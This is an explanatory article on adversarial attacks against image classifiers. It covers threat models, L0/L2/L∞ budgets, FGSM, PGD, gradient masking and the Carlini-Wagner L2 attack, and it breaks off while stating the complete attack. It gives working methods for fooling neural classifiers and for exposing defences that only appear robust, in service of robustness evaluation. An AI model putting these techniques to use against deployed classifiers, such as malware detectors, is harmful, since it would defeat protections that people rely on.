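# The Carlini-Wagner attack, AutoAttack and the one-pixel attack: how they work and what they show about a classifier's robustness

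## Deciding what the attacker may change and see

An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to an input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "ship" for a photograph, or "malware" or "harmless" for a file. Researchers mostly study the problem on images, where anyone can see that the changed picture still shows a cat. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such altered inputs adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

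They also found that random noise is a poor substitute for a search. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the changes found by searching had a standard deviation of about 0.06 and reduced the attacked networks' accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. So a classifier can do well in random trials even when very small changes to the same images would make it fail. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) make a similar point in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

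How hard the search is depends on what the attacker may do, so a tester first has to write down those rules, called the threat model. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use much the same headings in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST. Without a threat model, either no experiment could refute a claim of robustness, or a trivial one would, such as replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a ship.

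### From pixel values to an answer

To a classifier an image is a vector, a plain list of numbers. A grey image of h × w pixels supplies h × w of them, and a colour image three times as many, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts them in the range [0,1], and all the distances below use that range. Write x for the original image and δ for the perturbation, the list of amounts that the attacker adds. The sum x + δ has to stay within [0,1] as well, or it is no longer an image. Three collections of labelled images recur in the experiments:

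- MNIST holds handwritten digits in grey, 784 values per image, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, also in ten classes, according to the survey by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), *Adversarial Examples*.
- ImageNet holds larger photographs, and attack papers normally use its 1,000-class version.

The network produces one raw score per class, the logit. Call the logit of class i z(i). The softmax function turns the logits of K classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

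p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit. Two numbers describe how close it is to misclassifying an image whose correct class is y. The first is the cross-entropy, −log p(y), which training normally minimizes. It is near 0 when the classifier gives y almost all the probability. The second is the margin, which is the logit of y minus the largest other logit. The classifier gets the image wrong when the margin is negative.

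Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph of a cat logits of 4.0 for "cat", 3.0 for "dog" and 0 for "ship". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%, the cross-entropy is 0.33, and the margin is 1.0. A perturbation then moves the logits to 3.2, 3.5 and 0. The probability of "cat" drops to 42%, the cross-entropy rises to 0.87, and the margin falls to −0.3, so the network now classifies the image as "dog". Cross-entropy alone would not have shown that the decision changed, because a network that assigns probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% has a higher cross-entropy, 0.92, and still classifies the image as "cat". *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) makes the same comparison, noting that the margin, unlike cross-entropy, can be interpreted directly in terms of the classifier's decision.

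An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class, such as "ship", which is harder. Two success rates are comparable only if both refer to the same goal. With ten classes there are nine possible targets, some much easier to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report results for a random target, the easiest one and the hardest one. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, ran all nine targeted attacks on each of their CIFAR-10 images and counted an untargeted success if any of the nine worked.

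### Three distances

The literature mostly uses three measures of the size of a change. L0 distance is the number of changed pixels. L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value.

Here is one perturbation under all three. It changes two pixels of a colour image. In the first, red rises by 0.02, green falls by 0.04 and blue rises by 0.04. In the second, only red changes, by 0.08.

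- L0 = 2
- L2 = √(0.02² + 0.04² + 0.04² + 0.08²) = √0.01 = 0.1
- L∞ = 0.08

The L0 distance is 2, although four values changed, because Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once, whether one of its colour values changes or all three. They relaxed this rule only to compare fairly with earlier attacks that did not follow it, so it helps to check which count a paper uses.

The three distances can rank the same perturbations quite differently. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 values:

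| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two-pixel change above | 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| Every value shifted by 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

The changes in the last two rows have nearly the same Euclidean length, although one is a single glaring dot and the other is a faint shift across the whole picture.

The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size that the threat model allows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets ε for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L∞ distance or 0.5 in L2 distance, and for ImageNet at 4/255 in L∞ distance. These values are established in the literature and are small enough that an image's true class should stay the same. The two-pixel change is allowed under the CIFAR-10 limit for L2, since 0.1 is below 0.5, but not under the one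 for L∞, since 0.08 is above 8/255 (about 0.031).

The natural lower limit on the size of a pixel change is 1/255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an 8-bit image discards anything finer, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of exactly 1/255.

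None of these distances faithfully measures what a person sees, and Carlini and Wagner decline to pick a best one. For some tasks, the size of the change doesn't matter. A malware author can rewrite as much of the file as they like, provided it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that distance budgets are a highly limited model of real attackers, but argue that a classifier which fails against such restricted changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. They also say that an attack must stay within a defence's stated limit to refute its claim. If a defence claims robustness up to an L2 distance of 1.5, an adversarial example with an L∞ distance below 0.1 may be interesting, but it refutes the claim only if its L2 distance is also below 1.5.

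### The smallest change, or any success within the budget

An attack can solve either of two problems. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to: the classifier gets x + δ wrong, and x + δ stays in [0,1]

The double bars stand for the size of δ under the chosen distance. Szegedy and colleagues started with the targeted form of this problem, using the L2 distance. They could only approximate the answer, because a neural network's loss can have more than one local minimum.

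A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for any success inside it:

maximise loss(x + δ, y), subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and x + δ stays in [0,1]

Here a perturbation that uses the whole budget is as good as one that uses half, so the attack maximizes the classifier's error without trying to make δ smaller.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, sorts attacks into these two families and shows how one curve connects them. Suppose a tester runs a minimum-norm attack on five images. The classifier gets one wrong from the start, which counts as distance 0, and the smallest successful perturbations for the other four have L2 distances of 0.02, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.7. The accuracy under attack is then 80% at ε = 0 (the clean accuracy, measured without an attack), 40% at ε = 0.1 and 20% at ε = 0.5. This single run gives the whole curve,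 whereas a fixed-budget run gives only the point at its own ε, so the tester has to repeat it at other budgets to draw the curve. Papers on minimum-norm attacks often report only the median distance, which is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

### What the attacker sees

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and all its parameters, and so can compute gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to a CIFAR-10 image gives how fast the loss changes as each of the image's 3,072 values increases. One backward pass through the network computes all these rates, so the attacker knows whether to raise or lower each value to increase the loss.

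In a score-based black-box attack, the attacker submits an image, reads the probabilities or logits that come back, and submits another. The one-pixel attack by Su and colleagues needs only the class probabilities, so it also runs on models that have no usable gradients. An attacker with still less access sees only the predicted class.

Carlini and Wagner call the white-box assumption conservative and realistic, because an attacker who can only query a model may train a substitute on its answers and attack the substitute with full access. The resulting images often fool the original model too. Carlini and colleagues add Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the defender assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and keeps secret at most something easy to replace, like a key. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) similarly holds that the attacker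 should at least know the architecture and the training algorithm and be allowed to query the model. It also rejects artificial limits on computing time, since a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands weaker attackers, because they have less information about the model. But a model that has survived only one white-box attack may still fail against a weaker attacker.

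### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right both before and after attack. Ideally, it would count only inputs that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation, which is how Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues define it. They note that for the usual distance budgets, computing this number is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, this means that the computation needed for an exact answer becomes infeasible as the problem grows, and nobody can do it for a network of useful size. Testers instead run an attack and count the inputs that the classifier still gets right.

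Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 400 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 50%, which is an upper bound on the true value. Anyone can confirm the 400 successes by feeding the altered images to the model, so no later attack can raise the figure. A longer run or a different loss might break another 60 images and lower it to 44%. When an attack fails on an image, that doesn't prove that the image is safe. The attack may have had a bad step size, or the model may suffer from gradient masking, where its gradients are useless to the attack even though adversarial examples exist.

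A formal proof of robustness shows that no perturbation within ε changes the classifier's answer for a given image. Such proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but the bound is often far below the true value, and the guarantee covers only the images checked.

### Adversarial training, and what each attack is for

The defence that testers meet most often is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made during training. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical with an attack that needs only one gradient step, and on MNIST it cut their network's error on such one-step examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the idea as one problem inside another:

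minimise over the model's parameters: the average over the data of [the maximum over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y)]

The inner problem is a fixed-budget attack, and the outer one is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Robust accuracy has risen since then. Among the 186 RobustBench leaderboard models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined, the most robust CIFAR-10 model at an L∞ budget of 8/255 reaches 75.28% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

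Numbers like these depend on the attack used, and the three attacks here have different purposes. The Carlini-Wagner attack is a white-box, minimum-norm attack that looks for the smallest change that moves an image into a wrong class. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings at a given ε, and Croce and Hein propose it as the minimal test for any new defence. The one-pixel attack tests whether a classifier still fails when the attacker can change only one pixel, by any amount, and sees only the classifier's probabilities.

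## Starting with gradient-sign and iterative attacks, and where they fail

The simplest white-box attacks follow the gradient of the loss within a fixed budget, usually measured by L∞ distance. The Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack both address weaknesses in these attacks.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The attacker computes the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every value by the full budget:

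δ = ε · sign(∇loss(x, y))

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image's values, and sign turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0. The attacker then clips x + δ to [0,1].

The formula comes from treating the loss as linear. If g is the gradient, a small δ raises the loss by about g(1)δ(1) + … + g(n)δ(n). The L∞ budget lets the attacker choose each entry of δ separately between −ε and ε, so each product is largest when δ(i) has size ε and the same sign as g(i). The total rise is then ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and it grows with the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a budget of 8/255 can raise a linear loss by about 96 times the average absolute slope, although no value moves by more than about 3% of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly to resist many small changes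 that all push the loss the same way, whereas earlier researchers had attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks.

Take a classifier with two inputs and two classes, at x = (0.5, 0.5), and suppose its margin after a change is

1 − 3δ1 − 4δ2

With two classes, the cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−margin)), which rises whenever the margin falls. Increasing either input lowers the margin, so both gradient signs are +1 and the step is δ = (ε, ε). The margin becomes 1 − 7ε, so the step reaches the decision boundary (zero margin) at ε = 1/7, about 0.143. At that ε, the step's L2 length is √2/7, about 0.202.

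One step is exact here because the gradient is the same everywhere, so recomputing it partway through would change nothing. If neither input moves by more than ε, 3δ1 + 4δ2 can't exceed 7ε, so no perturbation with an L∞ distance below 1/7 reaches the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the method is also exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes. Their logistic regression model had a 1.6% error rate when telling handwritten 3s from 7s, which rose to 99% under attack at ε = 0.25.

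Adding a curved term makes the margin 1 − 3δ1 − 4δ2 + 30δ1². The gradient at the starting point doesn't change, so the sign step doesn't either. With a budget of 0.24, that step gives a margin of 1 − 0.72 − 0.96 + 1.73, or about 1.05, so the attack has made the classifier slightly more confident in the right answer. Yet an adversarial example exists within the budget, because δ = (0.05, 0.24) gives a margin of −0.035. The single step fails because increasing δ1 lowers the margin only up to 0.05 and then raises it, and the gradient at the starting point doesn't reflect this.

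### Smaller steps, projection and random starts

The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method:

x(0) = x
x(t+1) = clip[ x(t) + α · sign(∇loss(x(t), y)) ]

The iterative attack takes steps of size α, and after each step it clips every pixel value to within ε of the original and within [0,1]. "Adversarial examples in the physical world" used α = 1/255 and, at ε = 16/255, 20 steps.

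On the curved example, a step size of 0.05 works. The first step reaches δ = (0.05, 0.05), where the slope in the first input is exactly zero, so later steps change only the second input. The fifth step would bring the change in that input to 0.25, but clipping limits it to 0.24, which gives a margin of −0.035.

Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the accuracy of Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, even at the smallest ε they tried, 2/255. Accuracy then barely moved until ε reached 32/255, and approached zero only near 128/255, where people can no longer recognise the images either. The iterative attack found more adversarial examples when ε was below 48/255, with much finer changes. A targeted version, which steps towards the class the network considers least likely, made the network misclassify most images even at fairly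 small ε.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, uses the same update:

x(t+1) = P[ x(t) + α · sign(∇loss(x(t), y)) ]

P is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, this is the clipping that Kurakin and colleagues used. For an L2 budget, the attacker shrinks δ to length ε whenever it has grown longer, and steps along the gradient itself instead of its signs. (The name says "descent" because the attack descends on the negative of the loss.)

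In the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, the attack also starts at a random point within the budget. The attacker can try several random starts and count a success if any of them works. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 and a step size of 0.01, their adversarially trained network kept 95.6% accuracy against FGSM and 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD from one start. With 20 starts, accuracy fell to 90.4%, and raising the number of steps to 100 lowered it to 89.3%. Forty steps of 0.01 can change a pixel value by up to 0.4, enough to reach the edge of the budget from the original image but not always enough to cross from one edge to the other after a random start. On CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255, the corresponding network scored 87.3% without an attack, 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps.

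Mądry and colleagues also tested whether a better search could find much higher losses by running PGD on individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, from 100,000 random starting points per image. The runs ended at many points that were far apart, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks may exist. The conjecture assumes that the attacker has chosen a suitable step size and that the loss has a usable gradient.

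### A step size that never changes

Suppose PGD starts from the original point on the curved example again, this time with a step size of 0.1. The first input moves from 0 to 0.1, past the best value of 0.05, and then keeps alternating between 0 and 0.1. At both values, its contribution to the margin is zero. Once the second input reaches its limit of 0.24, the margin stays at 0.04 no matter how many more iterations PGD runs, so the tester would count the original point as robust.

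A random start may make the attack succeed. If the first input starts at 0.03, it alternates between 0.03, where the margin is −0.023 and the classifier is wrong, and 0.13, where the classifier is right. The run may end at 0.13, so the attacker needs to check every point along the way to be sure of noticing the success.

Croce and Hein saw the same stalling on real networks. They ran PGD with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, for 1,000 iterations with seven fixed step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except at extremely small step sizes, which did not give better results. Their attack, which adjusts the step size automatically, reached higher losses on the same networks. So a large number of iterations is poor evidence that an attack was strong.

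Can the course of an attack reveal anything that the final accuracy doesn't? Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD runs on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing. The study compares three versions of one small network: one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training at different budgets. Accuracy under attack, with three random starts per image, was:

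| Training | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule computed the loss curves using a single random start on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The two adversarially trained networks ended at similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that the loss curve does not reliably distinguish a robust network from a weaker one.

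The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the losses come from attacks at ε = 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1, the two networks have accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so we would expect similar losses.

Durgule also measured the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps, which is more informative. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Under attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks are about equally robust, the similarity early in the attack averaged 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. A steady gradient direction therefore doesn't indicate robustness, at least on this one small network. Durgule found that the number of steps before the first misclassification separated the networks most clearly. This is almost guaranteed, because the share of images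 never misclassified during the 20 steps is itself a robust accuracy.

### A loss whose gradient vanishes

Even with a good step size, the attack can fail because of the cross-entropy. Written in terms of the logits, the loss is

−log p(y) = −z(y) + log[exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit z(i) is exp(z(i)) divided by the sum in the brackets, which is p(i). The loss therefore changes at rate p(y) − 1 as the correct class's logit rises, and at rate p(i) as another logit rises. Carrying this back to the image with the chain rule gives

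∇loss = (p(y) − 1) · ∇z(y) + the sum over i ≠ y of p(i) · ∇z(i)

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p(y). So as p(y) nears 1, every coefficient in this formula nears zero, and the gradient shrinks. Ordinary training pushes p(y) toward 1.

A small gradient is harmless to a sign attack in exact arithmetic, since the sign of 0.000001 is the same as the sign of 1,000. The trouble starts when the computer rounds. Take four classes with logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, of which the first is correct. Its probability is about 0.86. Multiplying all the logits by 10 or 100 leaves their order, and so the decision, unchanged. The coefficients come out as follows in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual number format for neural networks:

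| Logits | p(1) | Coefficient of ∇z(1) | Coefficient of ∇z(2) | Coefficient of ∇z(3) | Coefficient of ∇z(4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.86 | −0.138 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 50, 30, 10, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 500, 300, 100, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the exact probability of the second class is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero because the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵. All four computed coefficients are zero, so the gradient is zero however strongly the logits depend on the image. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point.

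In the middle row, p(1) is just below 1, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers lie about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer rounds it to exactly 1 and the term for the correct class disappears. The attack still changes the input, but only to raise the other logits, even if the correct one rises faster. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) identifies both underflow to zero and rounding as key sources of error in attacks that use cross-entropy.

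Croce and Hein tested how the scale of the logits affects PGD by attacking a published CIFAR-10 defence after dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. They ran 100 iterations at ε = 0.031 on 1,000 test images. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy. Carlini and Wagner had already traced failed attacks on defensive distillation, an early defence, to the same cause. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one. FGSM still failed on the distilled networks after the same division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks in voting, also reports zero gradients during 20-step PGD runs and traces them to 32-bit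 arithmetic at the softmax layer.

### Gradient masking

The classifier whose logits are 100 times larger assigns every image to the same class as the original, so it has the same adversarial examples at the same distances. But PGD on the cross-entropy can no longer follow its gradients to find them. This effect, called gradient masking, raises the measured robust accuracy without changing the true robust accuracy.

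*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) counts a gradient as masked if it is zero, points in the wrong direction or is too noisy to be useful, and notes that a defender may cause masking without intending or knowing it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reserves the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily causes masking, for example by including an operation that has no derivative. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), masking is one of the most common reasons a defence looks effective but later breaks.

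An attacker may not need the masked gradients. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), adversarial examples computed on a substitute model fooled a model trained on small perturbations up to 71.25% of the time.

Adversarial training with FGSM can itself produce masking. The training lowers the loss on the examples that one gradient step finds, and a network can achieve this either by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface near the training images so that the single step goes the wrong way, as in the curved example. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found the second outcome in an Inception v3 network trained on one-step examples. A white-box one-step attack gave an error rate of 26.6%. The same kind of attack gave 36.3% when it was computed on a different, undefended network and then transferred, even though it used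 no gradients from the trained network. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than those of an ordinary Inception v3 (0.17 against 0.10), so they had not vanished, but one-step and multi-step attacks agreed even less on the direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 compared with 0.13.

Tramèr and colleagues countered this by adding a small random step before the gradient step, which moves the attack out of the sharply curved region around the image. The attack still needs only one gradient, and it did much better than plain FGSM at the same perturbation size.

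### What the simple attacks are good for

Carlini and Wagner describe FGSM as designed to be fast rather than optimal. It needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and this speed is still a reason to use it. FGSM cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' undefended MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%, which was enough to show that the network was not robust. Tramèr and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that one-step perturbations also transfer to other models more often than iterative ones do.

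Speed matters most in adversarial training, where the attack runs on every training image repeatedly. With the seven-step PGD that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, each batch needs seven backward passes for the attack and one to update the parameters, while FGSM needs two in total. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) calls training on PGD examples the de facto standard, but researchers keep working on one-step versions because these need less computation. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) gives the same reason for this work.

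Training on one-step adversarial examples can work well at small budgets. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss at these budgets is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD produce similar examples. At larger budgets, their FGSM-trained networks had no robustness against PGD.

The failure can also come suddenly. In catastrophic overfitting, as *SORA* (2026) describes it, accuracy against PGD drops to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy against FGSM climbs rapidly. Someone who monitors training with FGSM alone would see an improvement. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds an early sign of the collapse: on a few training examples, the attack step lowers the loss it is meant to raise, as the sign step did in the curved example. Its remedy is to penalize changes in those examples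 during training, which adds little computation. A simpler remedy is to start each FGSM step from a random point. *SORA* credits Wong and colleagues (2020) with showing that this can prevent the collapse, and a later variant, N-FGSM, draws the starting noise from a range wider than ε.

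## Finding the smallest change with the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack

Unlike FGSM and PGD, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack needs no budget, because it is a minimum-norm attack. Gradient descent can't solve the minimum-norm problem directly, so most of the attack's parts turn it into one that gradient descent can solve.

### Turning the constraint into a penalty

In the targeted form of the problem, the classifier has to assign x + δ to a chosen class t. This condition causes the trouble. As the image changes, the predicted class stays the same until the image crosses a decision boundary, and then it jumps, so the condition has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

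minimise c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), subject to: x + δ stays in [0,1]

The loss, typically the cross-entropy, is low when the classifier favours the target class t, and the constant c sets how much weight distance gets relative to the loss. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" minimised the sum for different values of c, using a version of L-BFGS that accepts limits on each variable. L-BFGS is an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients.

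Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum but moved the constant to the other term:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), subject to: x + δ stays in [0,1]

Here f can be any function that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier assigns x + δ to t. Carlini and Wagner compared seven such functions.

### Seven candidates for f

Of the seven, two use the logarithm of a probability (the cross-entropy and a rescaled logarithm of p(t)), three use the probabilities directly, and two use the logits. In the table, (a)⁺ means a if a is positive and 0 otherwise, and softplus(a) = log(1 + exp(a)) is a smooth version of (a)⁺. "Largest other" means the largest value among all classes except t.

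The test used 1,000 MNIST instances and combined each function with three ways of keeping pixel values valid. The results below are for random targets and the method that Carlini and Wagner adopted, a change of variables:

| Function f | Success | Mean distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| (largest other probability − p(t))⁺ | 44% | 3.22 |
| softplus of the same difference, minus log 2 | 44% | 3.47 |
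| (0.5 − p(t))⁺ | 55% | 4.03 |
| Rescaled logarithm of p(t) | 100% | 3.58 |
| (largest other logit − z(t))⁺ | 100% | 3.47 |
| softplus of the same difference, minus log 2 | 100% | 3.53 |

The mean covers only successful attacks, so the 3.22 for the probability difference leaves out the 56% of instances on which the attack failed and isn't better than the 3.47 for the logit difference. Against the hardest target for each image, the probability difference succeeded only 18% of the time. Carlini and Wagner chose the plain logit difference. Cross-entropy, which earlier researchers had suggested most often, gave the longest perturbations of the four functions that always succeeded. The functions ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

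### What the constant c does

Take the two-input classifier from the previous section, with a margin of 1 − 3δ1 − 4δ2. It has only one wrong class, so the logit difference equals the margin, and the attack minimises

δ1² + δ2² + c · (1 − 3δ1 − 4δ2)⁺

While the margin is positive, the sum is lowest where both partial derivatives are zero. That gives 2δ1 = 3c and 2δ2 = 4c, so δ = (1.5c, 2c), and the margin there is 1 − 12.5c. With c = 0.04, the attack stops at δ = (0.06, 0.08), where the margin is still 0.5. With c = 0.08, it reaches the boundary at δ = (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2.

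No perturbation shorter than 0.2 reaches the boundary. The gradient of the margin has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a perturbation of length r lowers the margin by at most 5r, and removing a margin of 1 requires 5r ≥ 1.

The sign step reached the same boundary at δ = (1/7, 1/7):

| Perturbation | L2 | L∞ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini-Wagner, (0.12, 0.16) | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| Sign step, (0.143, 0.143) | 0.202 | 0.143 |

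Each attack finds the smallest change under its own distance. If the threat model allows an L∞ distance of up to 0.15, the Carlini-Wagner point is outside that limit, even though another adversarial example is within it. The two changes have similar L2 lengths here because the slopes, 3 and 4, are similar. If 1% of an image's values had equal slopes and the rest had slopes close to zero, the sign step would still move every value by ε, and its L2 length would be about ten times the smallest possible.

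In this example, the minimum is at the same point for any c above 0.08, because f is zero beyond the boundary and only the distance term remains. On a real network with a large c, gradient descent first moves in the direction that reduces f fastest, ignoring distance, and may end at a boundary point that is further away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but found longer perturbations.

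Carlini and Wagner therefore use a modified binary search to look for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the length of the perturbation found this way was within 5% of the length found with the best c, and in 98% it was within 30%. On the two-input example, a search that starts at 0.01 and multiplies c by ten after each failure would succeed at 0.1. It would then repeatedly test the midpoint between the largest failure and the smallest success, trying 0.055 (failure), 0.0775 (failure), 0.08875 (success), and so on towards 0.08.

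### Why no single c suits cross-entropy

A fixed c works only if the two terms stay in balance along the whole path from the image to the boundary. Using logits makes this possible because they change at a fairly steady rate. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial example and found that the target class's logit was close to a linear function of position (correlation above 0.9).

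When a loss is computed from probabilities, its gradient grows sharply as the image approaches the decision boundary. If a two-class classifier has a margin of 14 on the original image, the cross-entropy of the correct class rises as the margin falls, at a rate of 1 − p(y). This rate is about 0.0000008 at the original image and 0.5 at the boundary. Carlini and Wagner measured almost the same range for their cross-entropy function, with an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the attack is therefore about half a million times too large by the time the image reaches the boundary. The function (0.5 − p(t))⁺ has the same defect, and its best constant averaged 10⁶.

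This argument fits a loss based on the correct class or on p(t) itself. It fits the target's cross-entropy, −log p(t), less well, because that loss is steepest at the original image. With two classes, −log p(t) equals the softplus of the logit difference, which did nearly as well as the best loss. So the changing slope probably doesn't fully explain why cross-entropy did worse in a targeted test.

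### Keeping pixel values valid

The condition that x + δ stays in [0,1] remains. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of enforcing it.

Projected gradient descent clips the image after every step. This can work badly with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, such as those with momentum, because they don't account for the change made by clipping. Clipped gradient descent lets the variables take any value and clips the image only inside f. A variable may then drift well above 1, where small changes to it no longer affect f, so the gradient of f with respect to that variable is zero even if lowering it would help.

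The third way replaces δ with a new variable w, which has one entry per image value:

x(i) + δ(i) = ½ · (tanh(w(i)) + 1)

The function tanh maps any real number to one between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, and the image stays valid however the optimiser changes w. In the two-input example, the original point (0.5, 0.5) corresponds to w = (0, 0), and the adversarial point (0.62, 0.66) to w = (0.245, 0.332). A value of exactly 0 or 1, such as a black pixel in MNIST, would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner stretch the range slightly.

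The method of keeping pixel values in the valid range mattered less than the choice of f. With the logit difference as f and random targets, the mean distance was 3.41 for projected descent, 3.47 for the change of variables and 4.11 for clipped descent. The change of variables has the advantage of working with any standard optimiser. Carlini and Wagner mostly used Adam, which sets a separate step size for each variable from running averages of its gradients and squared gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took much longer.

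### The complete attack

Put together, the attack searches for the w that solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), where x′ = ½ · (tanh(w) + 1)

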